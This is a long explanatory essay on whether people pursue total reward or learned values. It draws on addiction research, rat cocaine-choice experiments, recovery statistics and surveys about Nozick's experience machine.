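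The experiment also can't show which kind of agent the second network is, because the bandit offers nothing to pursue except the payout. To find out, we would need a task that the network could either do or skip and still collect the reward.

Other people's reports about cocaine work like Gwern's label. A reward tracker could hear that the drug feels wonderful and seek it out without ever having tried it. But it would also hear about the cousin who lost his flat, and if it took all the reports into account, it might stay away. Gwern's argument therefore makes it more plausible that people aim at reward, without making it more plausible that they would take cocaine.

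### Better credit assignment

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, raised another objection. He thought Turner was assuming that the brain is bad at credit assignment, so that reward strengthens only thoughts directly related to an action and not the broader goal behind it. Turner denied assuming this and asked how better credit assignment would lead to a different result.

Someone else in the discussion offered a deliberately made-up illustration, which Hubinger had not endorsed. A person spending a day alone can either take the most enjoyable drug available or leave drugs alone and text a favourite friend. Each day produces some pleasure, which the brain credits to whichever strategy the person followed. But the feedback from drugs is badly wired and often gets lost, while the feedback from social life always gets through.

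Let a day on the drug bring a pleasure of 50 and a day with the friend bring 10. If the brain credits the drug only one time in ten, the drug earns an average credit of 5 a day, and the friend wins. Other numbers give other results:

| Case | Average credit for the drug | Credit for the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Drug credited one time in ten | 5 | 10 |
| Drug credited one time in five | 10 | 10 |
| Drug credited every time | 50 | 10 |
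| A drug four times as strong, credited one time in ten | 20 | 10 |
| A dull friend, drug credited one time in ten | 5 | 3 |

So the person ends up on drugs if the drug is extremely strong or their friends aren't very enjoyable to be with. With perfect credit assignment, they would end up on drugs whenever the drug was even slightly more pleasant than the friend. If that is right, people care about friends because their credit assignment is flawed, and a better learner would aim at pleasure.

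Cocaine seems to cause the opposite fault. The drug raises dopamine directly, and on both Schultz's and Redish's accounts this makes the brain learn too much from it. It is hard to see why the brain would lose nine-tenths of the dopamine signal.

The illustration also leaves out effects that last beyond the day. Suppose that a day on the drug is followed by 20 days at −3. A perfect system would trace those losses to the strategy that caused them, giving it a credit of 50 − 60 = −10. The friend wins again, this time because the credit assignment is good. Better credit assignment favours taking the drug only when the drug brings more total reward.

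The example also has little bearing on people who have never used cocaine, because a strategy can't get credit until somebody tries it, and the person in the example has already spent days on the drug. At most, a non-user might have a general strategy of doing whatever feels best, which gets credit from ice cream and holidays and later favors cocaine. But a strategy of seeing friends and a strategy of seeking pleasure will both lead to dinner with friends on most evenings, and both will get credit for it. The pleasure-seeking strategy gains an advantage only on the rare occasions when the two lead to different choices.

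### Whether evolution supplied the refusal

Neither Byrnes nor his reader wants to take cocaine. Byrnes concludes from this that a brain that learns from reward needn't want drugs, while his reader concludes that learning from reward within one lifetime is only part of the explanation.

The reader argues that nobody can learn by trial and error in an environment where any mistake is fatal, yet people cope with cliffs and poisonous plants. The reader concludes that people mostly carry out strategies that evolved over many generations, supplemented by strategies from culture and only a little learning of their own. On this view, people care about real friends rather than the feeling of having friends because they evolved to do so.

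Byrnes agrees that evolution matters, but he thinks it works largely through reward. Falling off a cliff kills people, so humans evolved a fear of heights. The fear is an unpleasant signal, and each person uses it to learn how to behave near an edge. Some behaviours, such as vomiting, don't have to be learned.

If evolution made people refuse cocaine in particular, human biology should show signs of it. In *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008) argue that cocaine and most other common drugs are nerve poisons that plants evolved to stop animals from eating them. It is then strange that these drugs are rewarding, because plants shouldn't make poisons that encourage animals to come back, and animals shouldn't enjoy being poisoned. Sullivan and colleagues call this the *paradox of drug reward*.

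Sullivan and colleagues argue that the body has good defences against drugs, and so reject the common explanation that drugs are too new for humans to have evolved any. Liver enzymes in the cytochrome P450 family break down plant poisons, and the family expanded when plants and animals moved onto land about 400 million years ago. In a study of 11 of the human genes involved, from 93 people of varied ancestry, variation that alters the enzymes was about a quarter as great as variation that doesn't. This suggests that natural selection has kept removing faulty versions.

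The brain also recognises many drugs as poisons. *Ecology and neurobiology of toxin avoidance and the paradox of drug reward* (Hagen, Sullivan and colleagues, 2009) lists nausea, dizziness, headache and stomach trouble among the unpleasant effects nicotine and cocaine can have. Animals can learn to avoid a taste after a single bout of sickness, even if the sickness comes long after the meal, and most classes of psychoactive drug can cause this aversion.

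So far this supports Byrnes's reader, and evolution could help explain why some people try cocaine once and stop. But the nausea comes only after the dose, so it can't prevent the first use.

The pattern of drug use doesn't fit an evolved refusal either. Sullivan and colleagues report that in the American survey for 2004, 34% of people had used tobacco in the past year, 11% cannabis and 2.4% cocaine. The evidence that a drug serves as a plant poison is strongest for tobacco, which also often makes beginners feel ill. If an evolved dislike of poisons decided what people take, they would avoid tobacco at least as much as cocaine.

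Hagen and colleagues ask why the brain regulates its intake of these poisons instead of refusing them. They speculate that small amounts once benefited people. Nicotine, for example, kills parasitic worms, as do the main active ingredients of betel nut and cannabis. On their hypothesis, only poisons that our ancestors exploited, or close chemical relatives of those poisons, should be rewarding. Cocaine is very rewarding, so if they are right, evolution gave people an appetite for something like it, which is nearly the opposite of what Byrnes's reader needs. *The Pleistocene transition to meat eating* (Hagen, 2025) describes humanity's appetite for psychoactive plants as "voracious".

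Cocaine's reward may also be an accident. Hagen and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a low dose of cocaine made honeybees more likely to dance after finding food, as if they overrated it. The experimenters think this is a side effect of a poison that disrupts movement at the higher doses found in coca leaves. In that case, evolution would have produced neither an appetite for cocaine nor a specific defence against wanting it.

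There is better evidence of an evolved refusal in children. Hagen and others have since argued that children hardly use any drugs before the age of about ten because poisons could damage their growing brains. American children also drink very little coffee, though nobody campaigns against it as people do against tobacco, so restrictions alone probably don't explain the pattern. But this protection seems to fade in adolescence, when someone might first offer them cocaine.

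### Whether culture supplied it

Culture is a more promising source than genes. Cocaine use among American students has risen and fallen sharply within a few decades. Availability, fashion and beliefs about danger change that fast, unlike genes.

Byrnes thinks that learning from culture also depends on reward. People copy others, he says, because it feels like the right thing to do. A boy may adopt his mother's horror of cocaine partly because her approval is rewarding. His horror is then a learned value in a slightly wider sense than Turner's, because he picked it up without anyone rewarding him for turning down cocaine.

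A total-reward theorist can say instead that the boy learns from his mother that cocaine would make his life worse. The two accounts predict different things if he later finds out that the drug is less dangerous than she thought. He should become more willing to try it if he refused because he expected it to make his life worse, but he may not change his mind at all if he learned to find the drug repulsive.

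The student surveys roughly test this view. Fewer students see great risk in trying cocaine than in 1990, but about as many disapprove of it. If students disapproved only because they expected harm, disapproval should have fallen too. This favours the learned-values account, although disapproving of a drug is easier than refusing it. Some students may also disapprove of cocaine mainly because it is illegal.

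## How rewarding cocaine is and what it costs over time

Both accounts tend to rely on the assumptions that cocaine gives a higher peak of reward than anything else available and that it still lowers total reward. There is less to explain if the peak is ordinary, because turning down an ordinary pleasure needs no special theory. If cocaine doesn't lower total reward, the total-reward account can't explain why people avoid it.

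### Cocaine or sweet water

In 1985 Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise gave rats unlimited intravenous cocaine and few alternatives. About nine in ten died within a month. The experiment shows that rats will take cocaine to excess when they have little else to do, but it doesn't show that cocaine is more rewarding than everything else.

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats a choice between two levers. One delivered 0.25 mg of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats tried each lever twice, then chose one or the other eight times, ten minutes apart. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty, and 94% of them preferred the sweet water. They took about three doses of cocaine a day, including the two from trying the lever, compared with about 30 in the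 same time when cocaine was the only reward.

The rats' preference for sweet water over cocaine was hard to shift. They chose cocaine over plain water, so they weren't choosing sweet water just for the sake of drinking. They still chose sweet water when each dose of cocaine was six times as large, half the dose that causes convulsions. They also chose it when they were already under the influence of cocaine, and after nearly three weeks of six-hour daily sessions in which their cocaine intake more than tripled.

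Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, reviewed five years of these experiments and found that only 16 of 184 rats preferred cocaine. Even among the rats with the heaviest past use, the share stayed below 15%. To measure the difference in value between the two rewards, they increased the number of presses required for sweet water while keeping cocaine at two presses per dose. The rats chose the two equally often only when sweet water required about eight times as many presses as cocaine.

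Three of the rats that preferred cocaine were tested again while hungry, with sugar water as the alternative, and they still chose cocaine. That looks much more like addiction than anything the other rats did, though three animals is a very small sample.

### Why this does not settle the question of the peak

Timing may explain much of the result. Sweet water reaches the tongue within two seconds, but injected cocaine seems to take tens of seconds to have its main effect on dopamine, and rats are extremely impatient. The hyperbolic formula from earlier, V = A / (1 + kD), shows how a delay can outweigh a larger reward. Suppose that sweet water is worth 10 and arrives after 2 seconds, that cocaine is worth 20 and arrives after 40 seconds, and that k is 0.1 per second. At the moment of choice, sweet water is worth 8.3 and cocaine only 4.0. If the rat has to wait another 60 seconds for either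 reward, sweet water is worth 1.4 and cocaine 1.8, so the rat should prefer cocaine.

Real rats behave much like this. With an extra 60-second wait before both rewards, 13 of 19 rats preferred cocaine, though none had preferred it without the extra wait. So cocaine may well have the higher peak for most rats, who choose the other reward because cocaine's comes slightly later. Few people would give up a large reward to avoid waiting 40 seconds, so we can learn little from the rats' original choice about how people would rank the two.

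Habit is another complication. Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed (2020), in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, trained 20 rats until they preferred saccharin to cocaine. They then made saccharin less appealing to half of them, first by letting them drink their fill and later by making them ill after they drank it. Those rats drank much less saccharin afterwards, but in a ten-minute test without any rewards they pressed its lever as often as the other rats. They evidently weren't comparing what the two rewards were worth at that moment. Still, habits form through past reward, so saccharin had been the stronger reward, in the technical sense, under the conditions of the experiment.

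Monkeys seem to like cocaine more than rats do. Lenoir and colleagues report that in earlier experiments most monkeys preferred high doses of cocaine to dry food, even when they lost a lot of weight. In some of those experiments, food took ten times as much effort to get as cocaine. But in another, which offered the two rewards on equal terms, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a sugar pellet. People are closer to monkeys than to rats, so this is a good reason not to rely on the saccharin results alone.

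The peak also depends on how someone takes the drug. According to *Neural circuit selective for fast but not slow dopamine increases*, a drug is more rewarding when dopamine rises faster, so smoking or injecting it is more rewarding than swallowing it. People who smoke or inject drugs are also more likely to become addicted than people who swallow or snort them. The rats in these experiments had cocaine injected into a vein, whereas someone at a party is more likely to snort it and get a lower peak.

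Cantin and colleagues found, as others have, that animals work harder for cocaine than for other rewards. When each reward required three more presses than the one before, rats kept going about twice as long for cocaine as for sweet water. But cocaine is a stimulant, and it was building up in their bodies as they worked. With a ten-minute pause after each reward, the difference disappeared.

### Whether the brain stores the peak or the area

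An experiment with electrical stimulation suggests that the brain doesn't always add up reward over time. In *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act to Boost Pursuit* (Hernandez, Breton and colleagues, 2010), rats held down a lever to earn a burst of rewarding pulses in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. On cocaine, they would spend two to four times as long to earn a burst. So besides producing a reward of its own, cocaine can make other rewards more attractive, or make the effort of getting them feel smaller.

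Rats also show what Hernandez and colleagues call duration neglect. Once a burst has lasted a certain time, making it longer doesn't make it any more valuable to the rat. Their model explains this with a peak detector, which passes only the strongest moment of each burst to memory. For example, two bursts with an intensity of 8, one lasting two seconds and the other four, would leave the same memory, although the longer one has twice the area under its intensity curve.

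If people remembered a night on cocaine like this, they would remember the rush but not how short it was. This result is a problem for the idea that brains simply maximise total reward. But it concerns a single burst of stimulation, and a rat could still learn separately about a bad day afterwards.

### Company, money and other alternatives

Besides sweet water, rats will choose company over a drug. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, Venniro, Zhang and colleagues (2018) let rats choose between a drug and time with another rat. Company stopped them taking the drug whatever the dose, even if they had high scores on a test for addiction-like behaviour. The drugs were heroin and methamphetamine, according to *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse.

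Venniro's group later repeated the experiment with cocaine. *What does a dollar mean to you?*, a paper about rewards in addiction treatment, reports that every rat chose company over cocaine every time, unless company came after a long delay or with a punishment. The review *Friend of the Devil* describes rats that first preferred a place they associated with cocaine and then switched to a place they associated with company.

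*A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* (Kearns, 2025) shows that these results depend on the details of the choice. In one experiment, rats chose alcohol over social contact about 80% of the time. In another, when baboons could choose often, they took about 80 doses of heroin and about 80 portions of food a day. When they could choose less often, they gave up much of the heroin and kept most of the food.

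It also matters whether the animal can get the other reward later. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues that Kearns describes, rats that could drink saccharin after each session as well as during it chose cocaine more often than rats that could drink it only during the session, presumably because they could choose cocaine and still have saccharin later. Oddly, rats that could get extra cocaine after the session did not choose less of it during the session.

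The experiments force rats to choose between a drug and company, which seriously limits what the results can show about people. Someone who takes cocaine at a party doesn't have to leave their friends, and can have a slice of cake the next day. They give up very little that evening, so most rats' preference for company doesn't explain why people refuse cocaine. The forced choice is a better model of a long habit, because someone who keeps using cocaine can eventually lose their friends.

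Cocaine may also partly substitute for company. In two experiments that Kearns describes, rats partly replaced one with the other when the effort needed to get them changed, perhaps because both are stimulating. If people are similar, cocaine should appeal most to those who are lonely or bored.

There is less evidence from people who choose between cocaine and money. Cantin and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which cocaine users diagnosed with dependence chose cocaine more often than long-term users without that diagnosis, at every sum offered. They also note that alternatives can reduce cocaine use in people as well as in animals, which fits the success of voucher schemes. But because these studies recruit people who already use cocaine, they can show that money competes with the drug but not how rewarding the drug would be to someone who has never wanted it.

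### How many people become dependent, and for how long

Most people who try cocaine don't become addicted to it. Cantin and colleagues cite surveys of people aged 15 to 54 in which about 12–16% of those who had ever tried cocaine became addicted. Among people who had recently started, between 4% and 16% became addicted within two years, depending on the statistical model.

Cantin and colleagues point out that many of the rest may have escaped addiction only because they never used much cocaine. Finding out whether they could use it heavily without becoming addicted would require a group of people who had all done so.

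The nearest thing to such a group is American soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam, where it was cheap and easy to get. The sociologist Lee Robins followed them after they came home, and according to Cantin and colleagues, about 90% of the regular users stopped, including men who had been physically dependent. Cantin and colleagues think the soldiers had used heroin because they had few other ways to make the war bearable. This is plausible, but coming home also took them away from their suppliers and from friends who used the drug, so we can't tell which change mattered most. The findings also may not apply to cocaine, since the soldiers were using a different drug.

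People who do become dependent on cocaine usually stop as well. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction*, argues from several American surveys that most people who become addicted to illegal drugs no longer meet the criteria for addiction by age 30, and about 80% by about 42. Most of them never had treatment.

For cocaine, Heyman used a large national survey that asked people when their symptoms had started and stopped. The share who had recovered t years after becoming dependent closely followed the curve

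share recovered = 0.98 × (1 − e^(−0.17t))

which means that about 16% of those who were still dependent, and who would ever recover, did so each year. He fitted similar curves for marijuana and alcohol, and they give these figures:

| Drug | Years until half have recovered | Recovered within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4.2 | 80% |
| Marijuana | 5.8 | 68% |
| Alcohol | 15 | 37% |

Heyman takes the steady rate as evidence for a stronger conclusion, that addicts keep the ability to refuse cocaine. If the drug gradually destroyed that ability, people who had been dependent for ten years should have been less likely to stop than those who had been dependent for two, and they weren't. But people also change as they get older. They may find a steady job or have children, which could make stopping easier at about the same rate as the drug makes it harder.

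The figures are probably somewhat too optimistic, because people who died of their addiction could not answer the survey. They also depend on people remembering when their symptoms began and ended, sometimes decades later.

The reasons people give for stopping include money, fear of jail, pressure from family and a wish to be a better parent. Worries about money and jail fit the total-reward account easily, while wanting to be a better parent sounds more like a learned value.

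### A risk of a large loss

Most people who try cocaine never become dependent, so the argument from total reward has to be about expected reward, as in the earlier example where one user in ten developed a habit. We can now put the real rates of dependence and recovery into that calculation, but keep the invented units.

Suppose that 14% of people who try cocaine become dependent. Dependence lasts about six years on average, excluding the 2% who never recover on Heyman's curve. If a dependent user loses 3 units a day after counting the highs, they lose about 6,400 units over the whole period. Averaged over everyone who tries the drug, the loss is 0.14 × 6,400, or about 900 units, which is far more than the 40 units gained from one high.

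For the average to be positive, the 86% who never become dependent would each have to gain about 1,050 units. If cocaine did them no harm, that would take 26 highs, or about three years at the nine uses a year that Grossman and Chaloupka found. If each use brought a net gain of only 10 units, it would take 105 uses, or nearly 12 years.

The 14% is the risk from starting to use cocaine, which for some people meant years of use. The risk from taking it only once must be much lower. But it would have to be below about 0.6% for a high worth 40 to justify the risk, and people who try a drug can't be sure they will stop after one use.

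Impatience matters more here than it did in the example of a single use. If dependence begins at once, the expected loss is

L = p × c / (h + σ)

where p is the chance of dependence, c is the loss per day, h is the daily rate of recovery (0.17 ÷ 365, or about 0.00047) and σ is the daily discount rate, so that γ = e^−σ as before.

| Discount factor per day (γ) | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 900 |
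| 0.9999 | 740 |
| 0.999 | 290 |
| 0.99 | 40 |

For a person with a γ of 0.99, the expected loss is no larger than the gain from one high. In the earlier example, where 20 bad days followed every use, the same person still lost 14.1 units. Here most of the harm is years away, so impatient people hardly count it. For patient people, the case against cocaine is much stronger than in the earlier example, unless they have good reason to think their own risk is tiny.

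### One evening at a time

Heyman explains addiction by arguing that someone can find cocaine the better choice every evening even though they would be better off without it. In an example with invented numbers, an evening without cocaine is worth 10 units and an evening with it is worth 13, but each use makels every one of the next 30 evenings worse by 0.4, whether or not the person takes cocaine again. Each use adds 3 units that evening and takes a total of 12 from the next 30. Someone who never uses cocaine gets 300 units a month, while someone who uses it every evening ends up with 13 − (30 × 0.4) = 1 unit an evening, or 30 a month. They keep using it because an evening without cocaine would now be worth 10 − 12 = −2 units.

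According to Heyman, hundreds of experiments on repeated choice show that people and animals usually consider only the value of the next choice. Experimenters can get them to pick the best combination of choices over time, but usually have to add signals that show how each choice affects later ones. This is a problem for the idea that people maximise total reward by default. Heyman suggests that people may consider total reward only in a few matters, such as drug use or raising children.

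People may not need to take the longer view if they have something good enough to do instead. In Heyman's model, some activities become more rewarding the more a person does them, as learning the piano might. Drug use then stays moderate even when the person decides one evening at a time. This could help explain why most users never become dependent, but not why most people never use cocaine.

### What stands in for a lifetime's reward

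Nobody has measured total reward over a lifetime, with or without cocaine. Researchers instead use rates of dependence and recovery, which are reasonable stand-ins for the worst losses. A diagnosis of dependence usually means that someone keeps using a drug despite serious problems at work, at home or with the law. Several years of this are unlikely to leave most people better off.

But the number of people who recover doesn't measure how much the addiction harmed them. Someone who stops at 30 may have lost a career and a marriage, or very little. Among people who never become dependent, some may have a heart attack, while others may have a few dozen enjoyable evenings and no lasting harm. To estimate how cocaine affects total reward for these occasional users, researchers would need to follow them for years and compare them with similar people who never tried the drug. Most people who try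 cocaine use it only occasionally, and the claim that it lowers their total reward is still largely a guess.

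## Whether people would refuse a high that cost nothing

Both accounts predict that most people will refuse ordinary cocaine, so their refusal can't show which account is right. Their response to a high without the harms could. Suppose a pill gives the same 40 units of reward as one use of cocaine in the earlier examples, with no crash, illness, habit or disgrace. The total is now +40 instead of −20, and because the reward comes immediately, it is +40 at every discount factor. On the total-reward account, anyone who believes this description should take the pill, regardless of how patient they are, while the learned-values account predicts that many people will still refuse it.

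It is less obvious why people would refuse a high that had no bad effects. A woman who refuses cocaine for her children's sake loses that reason if the high comes from a pill that can't affect them. She would have to object to the high itself, perhaps because she likes a clear head or thinks joy should be about something. A sharper test would offer people more total reward in exchange for something they value. Nobody can run that experiment, but philosophers have been asking people about an imaginary version of it for decades.

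### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone inside might feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing that the machine was producing the feeling. In a later version, the machine is for life, and friendly aliens provide one for everybody, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. Nozick thought we would refuse, and suggested that we want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality".

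He was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. But his example can also be used to test what people aim at. The machine should provide far more reward than an ordinary life, but anyone who used it would give up real friends and real achievements.

Most people refuse the experience machine when they read Nozick's description of it. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 version to students in New Zealand, and 66 of 79 (84%) chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Hindriks and Douven found that 71% chose reality in a shorter version.

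About a third of the students who refused the machine in Weijers's experiment gave reasons that ignored part of its description. Typically, they worried that the machine might break down, which the description rules out. Without those students, about 77% of the rest still chose reality.

A more serious problem is that people may prefer the life they already have, which psychologists call *status quo bias*. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed reversing the question by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tried this in 2010 with groups of 24 students. The encyclopedia reports that only 13% chose reality, but this figure is misleading because it represents three students in a group who were told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison. In another version, De Brigard told students only that their real life was not at all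 like the one they knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine. When Basil Smith asked a similar question of a more varied group of people in two countries, 71% chose to stay.

Weijers tried to remove the bias in stages. Rewriting the description to cut distractions raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger should do, instead of the student, added 12 points. Saying that the stranger had already spent half of his life in a machine added another 12, bringing the share to 55%. So the status quo matters, but the last stage, aimed most directly at it, produced less than a third of the increase.

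De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse Nozick's experience machine. If he is right, Nozick's example is poor evidence that people value reality. But that wouldn't show that they choose by total reward, because someone who did would choose the machine whenever it offered more, whether they started inside or outside it.

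The learned-values account explains the reversal better. A man who has spent 40 years in a machine has learned to love the people he meets there, so he has a reason to stay, just as a man outside has a reason not to enter. Weijers later wondered whether most of the apparent bias was a wish to keep existing relationships.

### A pill instead of a machine

Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill, the nearest thing in this research to harmless cocaine. The encyclopedia compares the pill to cocaine or amphetamines because it changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. With the pill, the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%.

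The learned-values account predicts a rise, because someone who takes the pill keeps their friends, their job and their view of the world. But nearly half still didn't choose the pleasure. This counts against the total-reward account, unless those people doubted that the pill was harmless. They may well have, since most people have heard of pills that turned out to be dangerous.

Another way to test the accounts is to make the rewards equal. In 2017 Rowland described two lives that contained the same pleasure, one in touch with reality and one not, and asked which a stranger should choose. More than 90% of people chose the real one. If people judged lives only by total reward, they should have been indifferent. But Rowland did not let them answer that the lives were equally good, so even a slight preference for the real life, or a guess, would have counted as choosing it.

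One of Byrnes's readers gives a simpler example. Button A makes a rabbit disappear, and button B makes it disappear painfully. After pressing either one, you take a pill that makes you forget doing so. Your later feelings are the same in both cases, but nearly everyone would presumably press A. A defender of total reward can answer that pressing B would feel horrible until the pill took effect. That is plausible for a rabbit, but it is harder to believe that a moment's discomfort would decide a choice about a whole life.

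### Whether grief explains the refusals

Herd thinks people could refuse to enter the experience machine and still be aiming at reward. A person considering it pictures the loved ones they would leave behind. Because they roughly average a few vivid outcomes, the grief of leaving can outweigh years of pleasure. He expects more sophisticated pleasure-seekers to enter the machine.

This explanation implies that people who refuse are making a mistake. Once inside, they would never learn that anybody was grieving, so the grief would not reduce their reward at all. Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, explains the same refusal without any mistake. In his model, a person's own happiness is the discounted sum of their future rewards, but this is only one of the things they want. For example, a parent of two might want

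own happiness + 0.5 × first child's happiness + 0.5 × second child's happiness + 0.3 × spouse's happiness

Tomasik gives a parent's own happiness a weight of 1, each child's 0.5 and the spouse's 0.3. Suppose the machine would add 100 units to the parent's happiness but take 80 from each of their two children and 100 from the spouse. The weighted total is 100 − 40 − 40 − 30 = −10, so the parent refuses, even though they know they would get 100 more units of reward and never find out about their family's loss. Tomasik thinks evolution made people care about their family's happiness, so he relies less on learning than Turner does, but he agrees that people can want things other than their own reward.

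If grief is the main obstacle, people should accept the machine once nobody is left to grieve. Weijers (2018) comes close to testing this in *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of workshop slides. He asked 140 American adults, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine, and 42% thought they should. He asked another 101 people to imagine that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, with no further contact possible, and 68% thought they should accept.

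So relationships matter a great deal, but about a third still refused even when nobody was left outside to grieve for them. Herd could reply that these people pictured some other vivid loss, and Weijers's slides don't rule that out.

The increase of 26 points is also hard to interpret. Weijers told both groups to ignore how their choice would affect others. If they did, they cared about losing their own contact with real people, not about grief. Otherwise, grief could explain the increase. He also asked what would be best for them, which may differ from what they would choose to do. A father might think the machine would be best for him and still stay out for his daughter's sake, so surveys worded this way probably overstate how many people would go in.

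### Whether reflection leads people to the machine

If refusing is a mistake, people who think more carefully should make it less often. One critic of Herd replies that any such tendency can't be very strong, because it is easy to find intelligent people who sacrifice reward for what they value most. The critic adds that even if cleverer people liked classical music slightly more than K-pop on average, a clever K-pop fan would not be making a mistake.

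The same critic also discusses people who really do live for pleasure. Someone who wants as many happy days as possible over a very long life has to spend decades working, exercising and saving for a distant future self, which can feel almost like living for somebody else. The critic argues that anybody who can put a plan ahead of their present feelings in this way could use the same ability to serve a cause or a child.

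Training in philosophy makes little difference in the surveys. In 2018 Löhr compared philosophers with other people on several versions of the experience machine and found the philosophers only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had ignored part of the description or added something to it. These results give no sign that practice at hard questions leads people to the same answer, though they don't measure intelligence.

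Another of Byrnes's readers thinks that people may well end up wanting to wirehead after enough reflection. This reader would hold off for now, because people may still discover a good reason to avoid it and because anyone who starts now would get a shorter and poorer version than if they waited for more resources and security. A patient person who maximised total reward would also wait for the better version. So a refusal today counts against the total-reward account only if accepting would not rule out something better later.

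Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI, once suggested that a friendly AI might tell us that we would prefer wireheading if we knew what it felt like. The post *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* replies that no argument can show that people are wrong about what they want. That seems too strong, because someone who is sure they don't want sushi, tries it and then eats it every week was wrong about something. But eating sushi doesn't change their other wants, while direct control of the reward signal could make them stop caring about nearly everything else. Being glad after wireheading is therefore much weaker evidence that a person wanted it all along.

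### Highs that people can already have

A few patients have had something close to a reward button. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode deep in her brain, in the thalamus, to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also gave her erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. She sometimes begged other people to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

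Her case shows how strongly direct stimulation can control somebody who has already tried it. It is weak evidence about whether people would accept such a device, because she had agreed to the electrode as a treatment for pain. She also lost much of the rest of her life to the stimulation, so it was hardly free of drawbacks.

In a more encouraging story that circulates online, psychologists supposedly gave volunteers a button that stimulated their "reward centre" and let them carry it around for about a week. Everyone used it and liked it, but only one man pressed it more than ten times a day, and he was trying to train himself with it. The person who tells this story could find only another retelling, so the details may be wrong. If it is true, it needn't count against total reward, because a signal that doesn't make people press the button more often is not much of a reward in the technical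 sense, however pleasant it feels.

One of Turner's readers thinks delicious food, which is legal and accepted, is a better everyday example. Another describes obesity as a weak form of wireheading. Turner accepts that food is slight evidence that people aim at reward, but replies that the vast majority of people don't build their lives around food.

The reader replies that people get full, which is a good answer because the tenth slice of cake brings less reward than the first, so somebody who maximised total reward would stop too. The reader adds that food is only one of many built-in rewards, and that people organise much of their lives around others, such as status and acceptance. Obesity is also a poor test, because the harms of overeating come years later, so people may overeat out of impatience or poor prediction, just as they may use cocaine for those reasons.

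A reader asked Byrnes why friends don't agree to admire each other all day, which seems like a free and legal source of reward. Byrnes admits that he doesn't fully understand human social instincts, but gives the example of two eight-year-olds, one who has just read about trains and one who has just read about dinosaurs. Each wants to see the other's excited face, so they compete over what to talk about. If they had read the same book, neither could have impressed the other. On this view, admiration is hard to fake because the reward depends on having something to show, so people who don't make such agreements may not be giving up any reward.

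### Pills for a mathematician

Another reader of Byrnes suggested that a mathematician would refuse a drug that made them feel as though they had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Byrnes thinks the answer depends on what the drug does. He supposes that mathematicians work on such problems because they enjoy making sense of things and want people to admire them, and he regards both as built-in rewards.

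| Offer | What Byrnes expects the mathematician to say |
|---|---|
| A pill that leads to a great insight and great admiration, but not for this problem | Yes, because it sounds like solving a different problem |
| A pill that creates a false memory of having solved it | No |
| A pill that gives the same good feeling, without insight or admiration | No, because it sounds like cocaine |
| The solution, told in secret, with full public credit | Yes, in at least some cases |

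These answers are Byrnes's guesses, and he has not asked any mathematicians. The good feeling alone is the high with no downsides from the start of this section, but comparing it to cocaine brings back the health risks and the disgrace. If the mathematician knew it was perfectly safe, the answer might change, and Hindriks and Douven's survey suggests that it would for quite a lot of people.

Byrnes thinks the mathematician refuses the false memory because it contains neither insight nor admiration. But someone who believed they had solved the Riemann hypothesis would surely feel proud, at least until a colleague asked to see the proof. If the mathematician would refuse even with a guarantee that nobody would ever ask, they want to have a proof more than they want to feel proud.

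The secret solution resembles Nozick's "result machine", which produces in the world any result that its user would have produced. Nozick found even this disturbing, because the machine would be living our lives for us. Byrnes explains differently why some people would refuse the borrowed proof. He thinks social rewards depend on what a person is thinking at the time, so applause may bring little reward to someone who knows they didn't earn it. If so, they give up almost no reward by refusing, and the refusal fits both accounts.

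### When an explanation fits every choice

The captured revolutionary who lets his torturers kill him rather than talk refuses to end an enormous negative reward, which is similar to refusing a high. Byrnes explains his silence by the reward of his comrades' admiration.

This explanation works whatever he does. If he talks, the pain was stronger, and if he stays silent, the admiration was stronger. Byrnes isn't defending total reward, but its defenders can use the same reply. If somebody refuses a harmless high worth 40 units, defenders can say that the person's disgust at the idea was worth −40 or lower. If the person also refuses a high worth 400, the disgust must have been worth −400 or lower. Because they can always add another hidden negative reward, their account fits any choice, so no experiment could count against it.

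Philosophers have had much the same argument about the experience machine. In 2000 Silverstein argued that people refuse it for the sake of pleasure, because pleasure shapes all their desires, including the desire for reality. The encyclopedia objects that this assumes people are motivated only by pleasure, when their answers suggest otherwise. It accepts a weaker version of the argument, that the immediate distress of plugging in puts some people off, just as fear of flying stops people from visiting places they would love to see.

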